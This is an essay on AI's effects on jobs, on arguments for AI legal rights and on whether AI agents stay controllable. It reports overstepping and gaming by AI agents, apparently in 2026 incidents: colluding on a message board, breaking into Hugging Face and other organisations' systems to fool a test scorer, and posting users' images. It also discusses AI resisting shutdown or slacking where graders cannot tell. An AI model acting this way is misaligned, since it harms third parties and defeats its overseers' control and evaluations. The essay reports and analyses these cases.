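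By then AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. Output per person doubled. It could have risen tenfold if people had been left with only a tenth of the work, but they still had to decide what to build, direct the AI and check the result. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the code than human ones did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

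The company kept its supervision costs down partly by supervising less. That seems to have worked so far, since developers did not have to undo or repair more changes than before. But code that nobody has read carefully can still cause trouble years later, which a study ending in April 2026 could not detect. He and colleagues consider the company unusually favourable to AI, and its gains closer to an upper limit than an average. There was almost no gain in its oldest code. Junior and senior developers gained about equally, so these results give the company no particular reason to stop hiring juniors.

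### More code, few more releases

A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the year before. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

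| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who counted commits might conclude that 36 programmers could now do the work of 100. Counting releases, the firm would still need 77. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally, a single stage of production looks like this:

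> output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This is some evidence, from one industry, for Aghion and his co-authors' argument that growth is limited by the tasks that are hardest to improve.

The number of new apps has risen in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are not very good or people haven't discovered them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. The gains there could be larger because companies don't need to find customers for it.

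None of this protects programmers if AI learns to review and release software as well as it writes it, because the elasticity describes a period when people did most of that later work. Demand for programmers does seem to be recovering, since SIEPR reports that online job ads for software developers have grown faster over the last year than ads for other occupations.

### AI developers automating their own work

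Anthropic and OpenAI say they have handed more of their work to AI than most of their customers have. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

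All these figures come from companies that sell the systems and benefit from seeming far ahead. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. The 80% is believable, because the company that He and colleagues studied reached 90%, but it doesn't mean that AI does four-fifths of programmers' work. The 26% would matter more if outsiders confirmed it, because leading a project includes some of the judgment that held back releases on GitHub.

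### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of an employer that replaced people with AI and later reconsidered. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents and resolving customers' problems in under two minutes instead of eleven. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always speak to a person.

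Klarna continued to automate, and later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company seems to have found that the assistant failed too often in some conversations but was reliable enough for most, so it brought people back only for the difficult ones. This lowers the estimate of how many people AI could replace, but it does little to help the agents whose work the assistant still does.

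### Why jobs have changed more slowly than AI

Most jobs include tasks that AI does well and others that it does badly or can't do. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with the consulting firm Accenture, estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks. If AI could take over 41% of bookkeepers' tasks entirely, a firm with one bookkeeper would still need her. A firm with a hundred could manage with 59, but it would first have to redesign every job to share out the remaining work.

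Firms are also not very good at using AI yet. Fuller told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, and that employees without training use it as "glorified Google". He expects this to change as cheaper and more specialised agents arrive. SIEPR compares the delay to that of the personal computer. Firms bought PCs in large numbers in the 1980s, but the machines did not clearly raise productivity until the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and reorganised.

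Some employers hesitate to cut junior jobs because they will need experienced people later. Executives have told Fuller that a new computer science graduate may no longer be worth as much to them, but that nobody becomes a senior engineer without first being a junior one. At one technology company, he helped redesign the junior job to include sales and product management. But a firm can let its competitors pay for training and then hire the people they trained, and if every firm does that, there will eventually be no experienced people to hire.

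Daron Acemoglu expects AI to remain fairly unimportant for the economy as a whole. Business Today reports his view that it will add around 1.5% to GDP over ten years, and that most firms using it aren't seeing real gains. His method is simple. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the total. Experiments suggested that it would cut the cost of each task by about 14%. So

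> productivity gain = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

GDP would grow by more than productivity because firms would also invest more. The cost saving is the weak point because it comes from experiments with early chatbots that helped people write or answer customers. Agents that do whole tasks could save far more. But if the saving stayed the same and firms used AI for all of the 20%, productivity would rise by only about 2.9%. A much larger forecast would be right only if AI did many more tasks, did them much more cheaply or created new things to sell.

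AI could hurt workers even if the low growth forecast is right, because it could be one of Acemoglu's "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people.

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks that what has happened so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. The earlier cost comparison shows why. In that example, an AI system whose failure rate falls from 10% to 4% is still not worth using, but at 3% it becomes the cheaper choice. AI could therefore improve for years without affecting employment figures, then replace many people after one more small improvement.

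Elmendorf expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades but thinks most of the people affected will find other work. He, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner have described a scenario in which about 3 million Americans, or 2% of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time. They compare this with the surge of Chinese imports that eliminated 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007. They did not say how likely the scenario is.

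### Courts and unions raise the price

Employers considering AI weigh the cost of dismissing workers as well as the cost of employing them, and courts in China have raised the cost of dismissal. Under Chinese law, an employer may end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company switched to AI and used this rule to dismiss a man who collected map data by hand. The arbitrators decided that the company had chosen to adopt AI for its own benefit, so this was an ordinary business risk that it couldn't pass on to him. In spring 2026, a Hangzhou court reached a similar conclusion about a man who checked the output of AI models. His employer had offered him another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused.

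These rulings probably slow replacement rather than prevent it. Lawful severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, and unlawful dismissal costs twice that. An employer who unlawfully dismisses someone with five years' service therefore owes ten months' pay instead of five. If AI did the job for 60% less, the employer would recover that money in about 17 months instead of 8. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the two decisions, although the authorities publish such cases as guidance.

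California has concentrated on who makes decisions about workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on automated management in October 2025, and in 2026 legislators introduced a narrower bill to ban relying on AI alone to fire or discipline someone. Such a rule would protect a driver from automatic dismissal over a faulty rating, but it would not stop a manager from replacing all the drivers with software.

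Protection against dismissal also does little for people who haven't been hired. Most of the US evidence suggests that firms have been hiring fewer young people, not firing those they already employ, and making dismissal more expensive gives firms another reason to cut staff by hiring less.

The Hollywood writers' agreement of 2023, which the Writers Guild of America won after a 148-day strike, limits how studios can use AI. AI can't be credited as a writer, and a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios must tell writers when material they provide came from AI, and can't require writers to use AI. The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for most television series, such as three for a season of six episodes. A studio that has to employ three writers anyway saves much less by having AI write the scripts. The writers could get these terms because studios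 still needed them, and production had largely stopped without them.

Hyundai's union in South Korea is trying to do the same before the robots arrive. In January 2026 the company presented a humanoid robot, Atlas, and said it would start using it in a factory in the US state of Georgia in 2028. The union responded that not a single robot would enter a workplace without its agreement. It said Hyundai wanted to cut labor costs, since keeping one position staffed around the clock takes three workers and about 300 million won a year in wages, whereas a robot, once bought, needs only maintenance. The union can make it costly for Hyundai to bring robots into its Korean plants, but it doesn't represent the workers in Georgia.

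## Unfree AI labour and the case for AI rights, 2010 to 2026

Hyundai's union expects robots to be cheap because nobody has to pay them. Most arguments about AI and jobs likewise assume that labour without wages or rights costs less. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, think this is true only for the owners. They argue that if companies own AGI, its work will be unfree labour, which means the worker may not refuse the work, leave it or keep the earnings. They argue that this would make nearly everyone except the owners poorer. They want to give AI systems some legal rights, which would also change what AI costs an employer.

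### Robots as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had defended the opposite view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010). She argued that people should build robots, sell them and treat them in law as slaves. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not people you own. Her definition of a robot includes digital assistants. She told the podcast Imaginary Worlds, in *The Robot Uprising*, that she chose the title because her earlier attempts to make the point under milder titles had attracted little attention.

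Bryson's main reason is that a robot's aims come from the people who make it. Human servants have their own plans, which their work may frustrate, but a robot minds frustration only if somebody builds it to. She therefore argues that builders have a duty to make robots that nobody owes anything to. They should back up a robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that no one hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

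She also has an economic reason. Virginia Woolf paid her live-in servants 1% of her own income of £4,000 a year. Hardly anyone today would work for 1% of a professional's salary, because poor people now have better alternatives. Robots could make personal service cheap again without anyone having to be that poor.

Bryson worries that treating robots as persons would let companies avoid responsibility. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi for the stranded passengers. If the law could blame the machine, the company that chose not to staff the station might escape blame. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against a 2017 European Parliament proposal to consider a legal status for "electronic persons". According to *Tool or Colleague?*, they objected on technical, ethical and legal grounds.

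### Four ways unfree AI could slow growth

Goldstein and Salib make their economic argument in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They expect AGI to be partly misaligned, and under present law a company would own it. They describe four ways in which this combination would waste AGI's abilities.

The first is low effort. Workers who can't keep what they produce have a reason to do as little as possible. An AI system with its own aims would do better work if its earnings helped it pursue them. But developers, unlike slaveholders, can use training to change a model whenever its work scores badly, so a model that visibly slacked would soon stop. Slacking could survive only where graders can't tell excellent work from adequate work, such as in original research or in checking another AI for hidden flaws. Extra effort may be very valuable in those jobs, so the problem could be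 important even if it affected few tasks.

Unfree workers also have little reason to innovate, because their owner would own the invention. This could limit growth, since economic models tend to predict explosive growth from AI only if it does research. But employees usually sign over their inventions too, and they still invent because they are paid to. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for some of their research, and the AI owns none of the results.

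Goldstein and Salib add that owners may themselves resist innovation, as slaveholders in the American South opposed technology that would have reduced the demand for labour. Yet slaveholders also adopted better varieties of cotton, which made the people they owned more productive. A developer might similarly hold back an invention that would make its existing models worthless, but it would risk losing customers to a rival that released one.

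The third loss comes from using labour where it is less valuable. Free workers tend to move to better-paid jobs, where their work is usually worth more. OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best model work as a researcher at Anthropic, however much Anthropic gained from it. An unpaid AI system also gets no wage offers from which it could judge where it would be most useful, so "AGI Einsteins" might end up in customer service.

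This comparison is weaker for software than for people. Copies of a model can answer customers and do physics at the same time if there is enough compute, and the developer sees what customers will pay for each. Slave markets also responded to prices. Owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the upper South to places where growing cotton was more profitable. But they had no good way to use what only the enslaved people knew. An AI system might also know better than its owner where it could be useful, and a misaligned one might not tell the truth if asked.

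The last loss is legal accountability. Someone who signs a contract or injures a stranger can lose money in court, so they have a reason to keep promises and be careful. An AI system that owns no property has no such reason, and the law can influence it only through a human owner, who may not know what it is doing. This problem arises even if AI systems work hard, and it grows as people supervise them less.

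The law may be able to fix this problem without freeing the AI. In *How to Count AIs*, Goldstein and Salib, with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, propose a new kind of company called an A-corp, owned by people and run by AI. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate to be legally valid. An AI manager that wanted money and compute for its own aims would avoid breaking the law, because damages would leave it with less of both.

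### What happened when workers became free

Goldstein and Salib's best historical evidence comes from Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861. They cite research by the economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya as showing that this raised national industrial output by 39% to 86%, and GDP by nearly 18%.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared provinces of European Russia. Serfs were 0.1% of the rural population in Arkhangelsk and 83% in Mogilev. Provinces with many serfs improved most after abolition in 1861, compared with their own earlier trends, as would be expected if serfdom had been holding production back. In an average province, industrial output rose by 48%, and the grain harvested for each seed sown rose by 16.5%, equal to about 39 years of normal progress. Army recruits from private estates who were born after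 the reform were 1.35 centimetres taller than those born before it.

The 48% fits within Goldstein and Salib's range, but it is an estimate for an average province. Comparing provinces can't by itself show how much the whole country gained, for the same reason that comparing US towns couldn't show how many jobs robots destroyed nationally. As a national illustration, Markevich and Zhuravskaya calculate that Russia would have been about 50% richer by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820, but they say this rests on important assumptions. In the published version (2018), they describe the effect as a "significant but partial catch up" by provinces that had lagged behind.

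Their explanation of the gain supports the claim about effort. A serf who produced more one year could expect the landlord to demand more the next, which economists call the ratchet effect. The reform fixed the payments, so peasants could keep whatever extra they grew. Grain productivity rose only in provinces where landlords had previously been unable to commit to fixed payments. Peasants in provinces that once had many serfs also began to choose crops better suited to the local climate and markets, which fits the claim about misallocation.

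So the most important change for grain seems to have been a promise that the landlord couldn't break. Other parts of the reform helped less. Village communes later took over the land and kept redistributing it among households, so a peasant who improved a field might lose it. This cancelled nearly half of the gain in grain productivity.

The other figures in the Windfall Trust essay are less useful. One is that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones, but East Germans were paid employees, not serfs, and they had older equipment and a planned economy. Another is that the 3% of Soviet farmland in private hands produced 40% to 60% of the country's food. Estimates for the 1970s and 1980s are closer to a quarter of farm output by value. The private plots specialised in potatoes, vegetables, milk and eggs, while collective farms grew most of the grain and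 supplied much of the animal feed.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya also list evidence on the other side. Output per person fell sharply in the American South after slavery ended, and the region stagnated for generations. Part of the fall came from freed people working fewer hours, which benefited them but not cotton buyers. Free AI systems might similarly work harder for people some of the time but spend the rest of their compute on their own projects, leaving people with less than before.

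### Three rights, and who would pay for them

Goldstein and Salib propose three rights for AGI. Property rights would let an AI system keep its earnings, spend them or start a business. Contract rights would let it make legally enforceable promises and rely on other people's promises to it. Basic tort rights would let it sue anyone who harmed or threatened it, so nobody could force it to work.

A company could offer its AI a share of the profits without any change in the law. But like the Russian landlords, the company could take the share back as soon as the AI had shown how much it could do, and an AI that can't sue has no good reason to trust the offer. This problem is a better argument for legal rights than the general record of slavery, but it applies only to AI that wants something for itself.

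Developers would still have little reason to support these rights. Goldstein and Salib accept that unfree labour was often "immensely profitable" for owners, and think this helps explain why it lasted so long. Suppose an AI system earns $40 an hour and uses $4 of compute, so its owner keeps $36. Goldstein and Salib suggest that developers could receive a share of a free AI's earnings instead. If the share were a quarter of what remained after paying for compute, the developer would get only $9. To be as well off as before, it would need the AI to earn

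> $36 / 0.25 + $4 = $148 an hour

which is 3.7 times as much. The largest effect that Markevich and Zhuravskaya report, on industry in provinces where land was especially scarce, was a factor of 2.8.

Everyone else might gain eventually. Goldstein and Salib imagine that AI systems end up consuming half of everything, but that the economy grows faster, so that in the long run the other half is worth more than the whole would have been. A one-off improvement would not be enough. If AI rights raised output by 18% once, as they say abolition did for Russia's GDP, people would have

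> 1.18 × 0.5 = 59%

of what they would have had otherwise. The growth rate would have to stay higher. If it rose from 3% a year to 5%, people would break even after about 36 years, and if it rose from 10% to 20%, after about eight.

AI rights could also protect human wages, because paid AI is a more expensive competitor. In the earlier example of a worker who costs $46 an hour, the employer would switch to AI if the AI failed less than about 3% of the time. If the employer also had to pay the AI $10 an hour, the maximum failure rate would fall to about 2%. Paying AI would soften the competition with slave labour that Wiener warned about.

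But free AI systems would also compete with their own copies. If anyone could make another copy, competition would push their pay down to little more than the cost of compute. Employers would get cheap labour again, and the AI systems would have no earnings left to keep and so no reason to work harder. A minimum wage for AI or a limit on copying might prevent this, but neither is among the three rights that Goldstein and Salib propose.

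### Trading with AI instead of fighting it

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a separate argument that the same rights would protect people from AI. Suppose a company has an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals, and could replace it with one that shares 80%. The company would want to switch off or retrain the first AI. That AI would be unable to achieve its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance would give the company and the government more reason to stop it.

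Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. "Attack" means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side, which people could do by shutting the AI down. The payoffs in the table are invented, and people's are listed first.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
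| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. They do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein think the more obvious legal solutions would fail. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would be hard to trust, since people might withdraw it as AI became more powerful. A peace treaty would fail too, because a side destroyed in breach of it could not go to court.

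Courts can enforce smaller bargains, though. People might give an AI system some compute in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from each deal, and an attack would end all later ones. If each side expects future trade to be worth 3, mutual peace is worth 6 and a successful attack still only 4, so neither side would want to attack.

Both sides attacking would remain a possible outcome, because staying peaceful while the other attacks still pays nothing. Each side therefore needs some confidence in the other. If p is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, peace is the better choice when

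> 6p > 4p + (1 − p), so p > 1/3

If trade were worth only 1.5 to each side, p would have to exceed two-thirds. If trade were worth less than 1, attacking would again always be better.

Much therefore depends on what people could offer AI. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI at some valuable tasks for a time, and to keep a comparative advantage in others after that. But comparative advantage may give AI very little reason to stay at peace with people. In Restrepo's model economy of food and power, 4,000 units of compute make 100 baskets without any people. Ten workers add 7.5 baskets and receive all 7.5 in wages. If AI owned the compute, it would have 100 baskets whether or not it traded with the workers.

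Peace would then depend on people having something else that AI needed, such as land or a unique skill. Like workers' bargaining power, the safety argument gets weaker as AI stops depending on human work. AI with money and enforceable contracts might also be more likely to win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen, and see these rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI.

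Even a peaceful AI could come to own most of the economy. It would need no food or pension, so it could reinvest nearly everything it earned. If AI systems started with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grew by 10% a year, while people's grew by 3% because they spent more of their returns, AI would own half of all wealth after about 70 years. People would be almost eight times as rich as they were at the start, but would have far less relative power. Goldstein and Salib would tax large fortunes, whether people or AI owned them. That requires a government that can still tax its richest residents, who could by then include very capable AI systems with money for lobbying.

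### Willing servants

Slaves and serfs had their own plans before anyone forced them to work, but training may shape an AI's aims from the start. If developers could make AI want nothing except to do its job well, it would work hard for no pay, and freeing it would not make it work harder. Goldstein and Salib's economic argument therefore depends on AI being misaligned. They think some misalignment is very likely, partly because current systems sometimes deceive people or resist shutdown.

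Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong to create willing AI servants. The question arises only if AI has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. Many people doubt that current AI does.

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks it could be acceptable to design artificial people who want to serve. In *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can make an artificial person with any desires its user chooses, such as someone who loves washing laundry as much as people love good food. He argues that we didn't choose the desires evolution gave us, yet we don't think that makes us unfree. If evolution could one day produce a person who loved laundry, an exact copy from the machine should be just as free. He also argues that making the laundry-lover instead of a sculptor doesn't harm the laundry-lover, because the sculptor would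 have been somebody else.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, disagrees, even about servants who are happy and free to leave. He thinks that a being whose every wish derives from someone else's wishes doesn't govern itself. He compares such a servant to a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites only his friends and ignores her own preferences. She may be content, but she lacks self-respect, and the servant's case is worse because it has no desires of its own.

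The disagreement is partly about whether two identical minds can differ in freedom because of how they came to exist. Bales thinks they can. In his example, a dean hypnotises a relaxed student, Beth, to make her as hardworking as her colleague Ann. The two then have much the same motives, but only Ann's are really her own. Petersen could reply that Beth had earlier wishes for the dean to override, whereas the laundry-lover had none. Bales answers that designing someone purely as a tool is disrespectful even if there were no earlier wishes to override.

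He also rejects the idea that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. He gives the example of a couple who have a child to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child preferred that life to never having existed. This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody is harmed, though it doesn't show that a happy servant's life is like a slave's. Petersen admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about his conclusion. Bales claims only that there are strong reasons against creating willing servants, which other reasons might outweigh.

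If made law, each view would affect the price of AI labour differently. Bryson's would keep it cheap, as long as builders could make AI that nobody owed anything to. Petersen thinks it would be wrong to force an artificial person to keep working if it reasoned its way out of wanting its job, so employers would again face some risk of refusal. Bales's view could raise the price most, because developers would have to give any AI with moral status some wishes of its own, and it might then want something in return for its work. Such an AI would also be more like the workers in Goldstein and Salib's argument, who do less when they can't keep what they earn.

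### Doctorow's objection

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks that even discussing AI rights helps the companies that sell AI. In *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy*, published on his blog Pluralistic in July 2026, he argues that the main difference between a worker and a machine is that a boss owes the worker moral consideration. He says AI companies are offering bosses "a new kind of slave", who does a person's job but is owed nothing. In his view, anyone who campaigns for robot rights accepts that chatbots are persons, and so supports the companies' claims about how good their product is.

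Doctorow thinks AI does many jobs badly and often relies on poorly paid people overseas, whose working conditions customers never have to think about. If he is right, AI seems cheap partly because it relies on human workers with little power to complain, and giving rights to the software would not help them.

His objection is more convincing when applied to publicity about AI rights than to the rights themselves. If AI gained the rights to be paid and to refuse work, the salesman could no longer sell it as a slave. And an AI system that could suffer would matter morally even if saying so helped somebody's marketing.

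Doctorow makes a stronger argument in *Rights for robots*, an essay published on Pluralistic in April. He used to accept that being considerate to chatbots makes people more considerate to each other, but changed his mind after hearing the writer Michael Pollan compare AI personhood to corporate personhood. Doctorow believes giving companies the rights of persons has damaged politics and the environment, because their owners can use those rights to gain more power over everyone else. Salib and Goldstein use the same precedent to argue for AI rights, since companies already own property, sign contracts and sue without being human.

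Salib and Goldstein's three rights don't include a right to spend money on politics. But American companies could own property and make contracts long before the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that they could spend unlimited amounts on election campaigns, independently of the candidates. A narrow set of AI rights could expand in the same way, especially if AI systems or their owners had the money to argue for more rights.

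## Whether AI agents stay obedient as they grow more capable, 2022 to 2026

AI is cheap labour only if it does what its employer wants and the employer can stop it when it doesn't. In 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, a failure meant a bad answer that the user could ignore. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' computers during tests, and OpenAI had suspended some of its training to improve its safeguards. These incidents are the best evidence yet on whether control weakens as AI improves, but most happened in conditions very unlike an ordinary workplace.

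### Why control might weaken

Norbert Wiener claimed in 1960 that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. One modern reason to agree is that people can't check work they don't understand or don't have time to read. At the company whose programmers doubled their output with AI, human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a more extreme case of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, AI would make a decade's progress in a year, and people would have about five weeks to check what now takes a year to produce.

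Long tasks also require discretion, because an employer who hands over a two-week project can't list every allowed step. The agent has to decide when to work around an obstacle and when to stop and ask. Suppose it faces one such decision an hour and wrongly goes ahead once in a hundred times. It will overstep in 1% of one-hour tasks but 33% of forty-hour tasks. To overstep in only 1% of forty-hour tasks, it would have to make that mistake no more than about once in 4,000 decisions. As its tasks get longer, an agent therefore has to become much more obedient to stay equally safe.

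Competition might stop employers from waiting for that improvement. Hendrycks wrote with a former head of Google and the founder of Scale AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect firms that insist on human decisions to lose business to firms that don't. They add that people who hand decisions to AI one at a time, to save time or money, eventually lose the skills they would need to take them back.

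Switching AI off also becomes more expensive as people depend on it more, which gives firms less reason to do it even when the off switch works. Suppose a firm gets an alert that its agents are about to do $500,000 of damage. If the firm still has staff who can take over, stopping the agents for a day might cost $5,000, so it should stop them if there is more than a 1% chance that the alert is right. If it has dismissed those staff, stopping the agents for a day might cost $50,000, and it would make financial sense to ignore any alert with less than a 10% chance of being right.

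### Why control might hold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, so developers who want customers have to make it reliable. They give the example of self-driving cars, which Uber and Cruise gave up on after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

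Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's jobs to change rather than disappear. They think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as many workers became machine operators when machines took over physical work. This includes deciding what AI should do, limiting what it can access, auditing its work and building automatic cut-offs. On this view, people don't need to be as intelligent as an AI system to control it, just as a crane operator doesn't need to be as strong as the crane.

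Developers can also train AI to behave well, and they can monitor what it does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have a second model read this reasoning and alert them to problems. This method, chain-of-thought monitoring, gives people some of the timely information that Wiener thought they would lack. It depends on the written reasoning being readable and reasonably honest.

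The argument that market pressure will keep AI agents obedient is strongest for failures that customers notice and suffer from. A car crash is obvious, and the public quickly learns which company's car it was. But a firm may not notice that its agent has broken into someone else's computer, and even if it does, other people suffer most of the damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead set up a shared message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research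 clusters. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, studied what the agents did. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test and 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined to find out how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring software into accepting answers they had got by cheating. They had misunderstood OpenAI's version of the scoring, which did not check for the kind of cheating they were trying to hide, so the attack did not improve their scores.

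OpenAI explains this partly by saying that the agents were too persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some earlier cheating. The agents resembled Wiener's bottle factory, which overproduces, more than his Greek philosopher, because they were not trying to avoid work.

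But some of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was wrong. One stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. An employer could not have relied on either response, because copies of the same model behaved differently after reading the same messages.

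OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion into Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. The main intrusion began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before a security alert at OpenAI led the company to investigate.

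The full cost isn't public. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that, according to California's legal complaint, the attack lasted two and a half days and involved about 17,600 hostile actions, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. If that team had ten people who each cost $100 an hour, two 40-hour weeks of their time alone would have cost $80,000. OpenAI says its response came at "significant cost" and delayed its research, but gives no figure.

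For the outside investigation, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the part of the report reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, and its agreement with the investigators did not cover how well its safeguards worked. The investigation therefore gives some independent support to the counts of agents, but not to most of OpenAI's claims about its monitoring.

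### Other tests and internal work

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). It later found a fourth. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access, found nothing else as serious.

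People were more clearly to blame in these four cases than in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic says Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had connected the test to the real internet by mistake. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get. An agent that attacks a real company because someone told it the company was imaginary is dangerous but not necessarily disobedient.

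Claude also overstepped during Anthropic's ordinary internal work. Hindustan Times' *Claude’s unauthorised access to US voter data raises concerns* reports that, without being asked, Claude got around a fee to obtain vote totals from Georgia for a statistics project. It did not enter the voter registration system or change any records. Claude also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and submitted 19 incomplete visa applications. These actions caused no confirmed harm, but IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says Anthropic's disclosures about government sites prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

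According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare public health insurance system, a software packaging service and a German programming forum. They also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites, whether or not the agents were working for those users at the time.

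California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR did record dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

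These counts are a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because companies define incidents differently and rarely publish how many hours their agents worked without one. The true number is probably higher, since CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that firms often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. More incidents in 2026 could mean that agents became less obedient, but could also mean that companies used more of them, gave them harder tasks or started looking for incidents.

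### What has gone wrong in ordinary use

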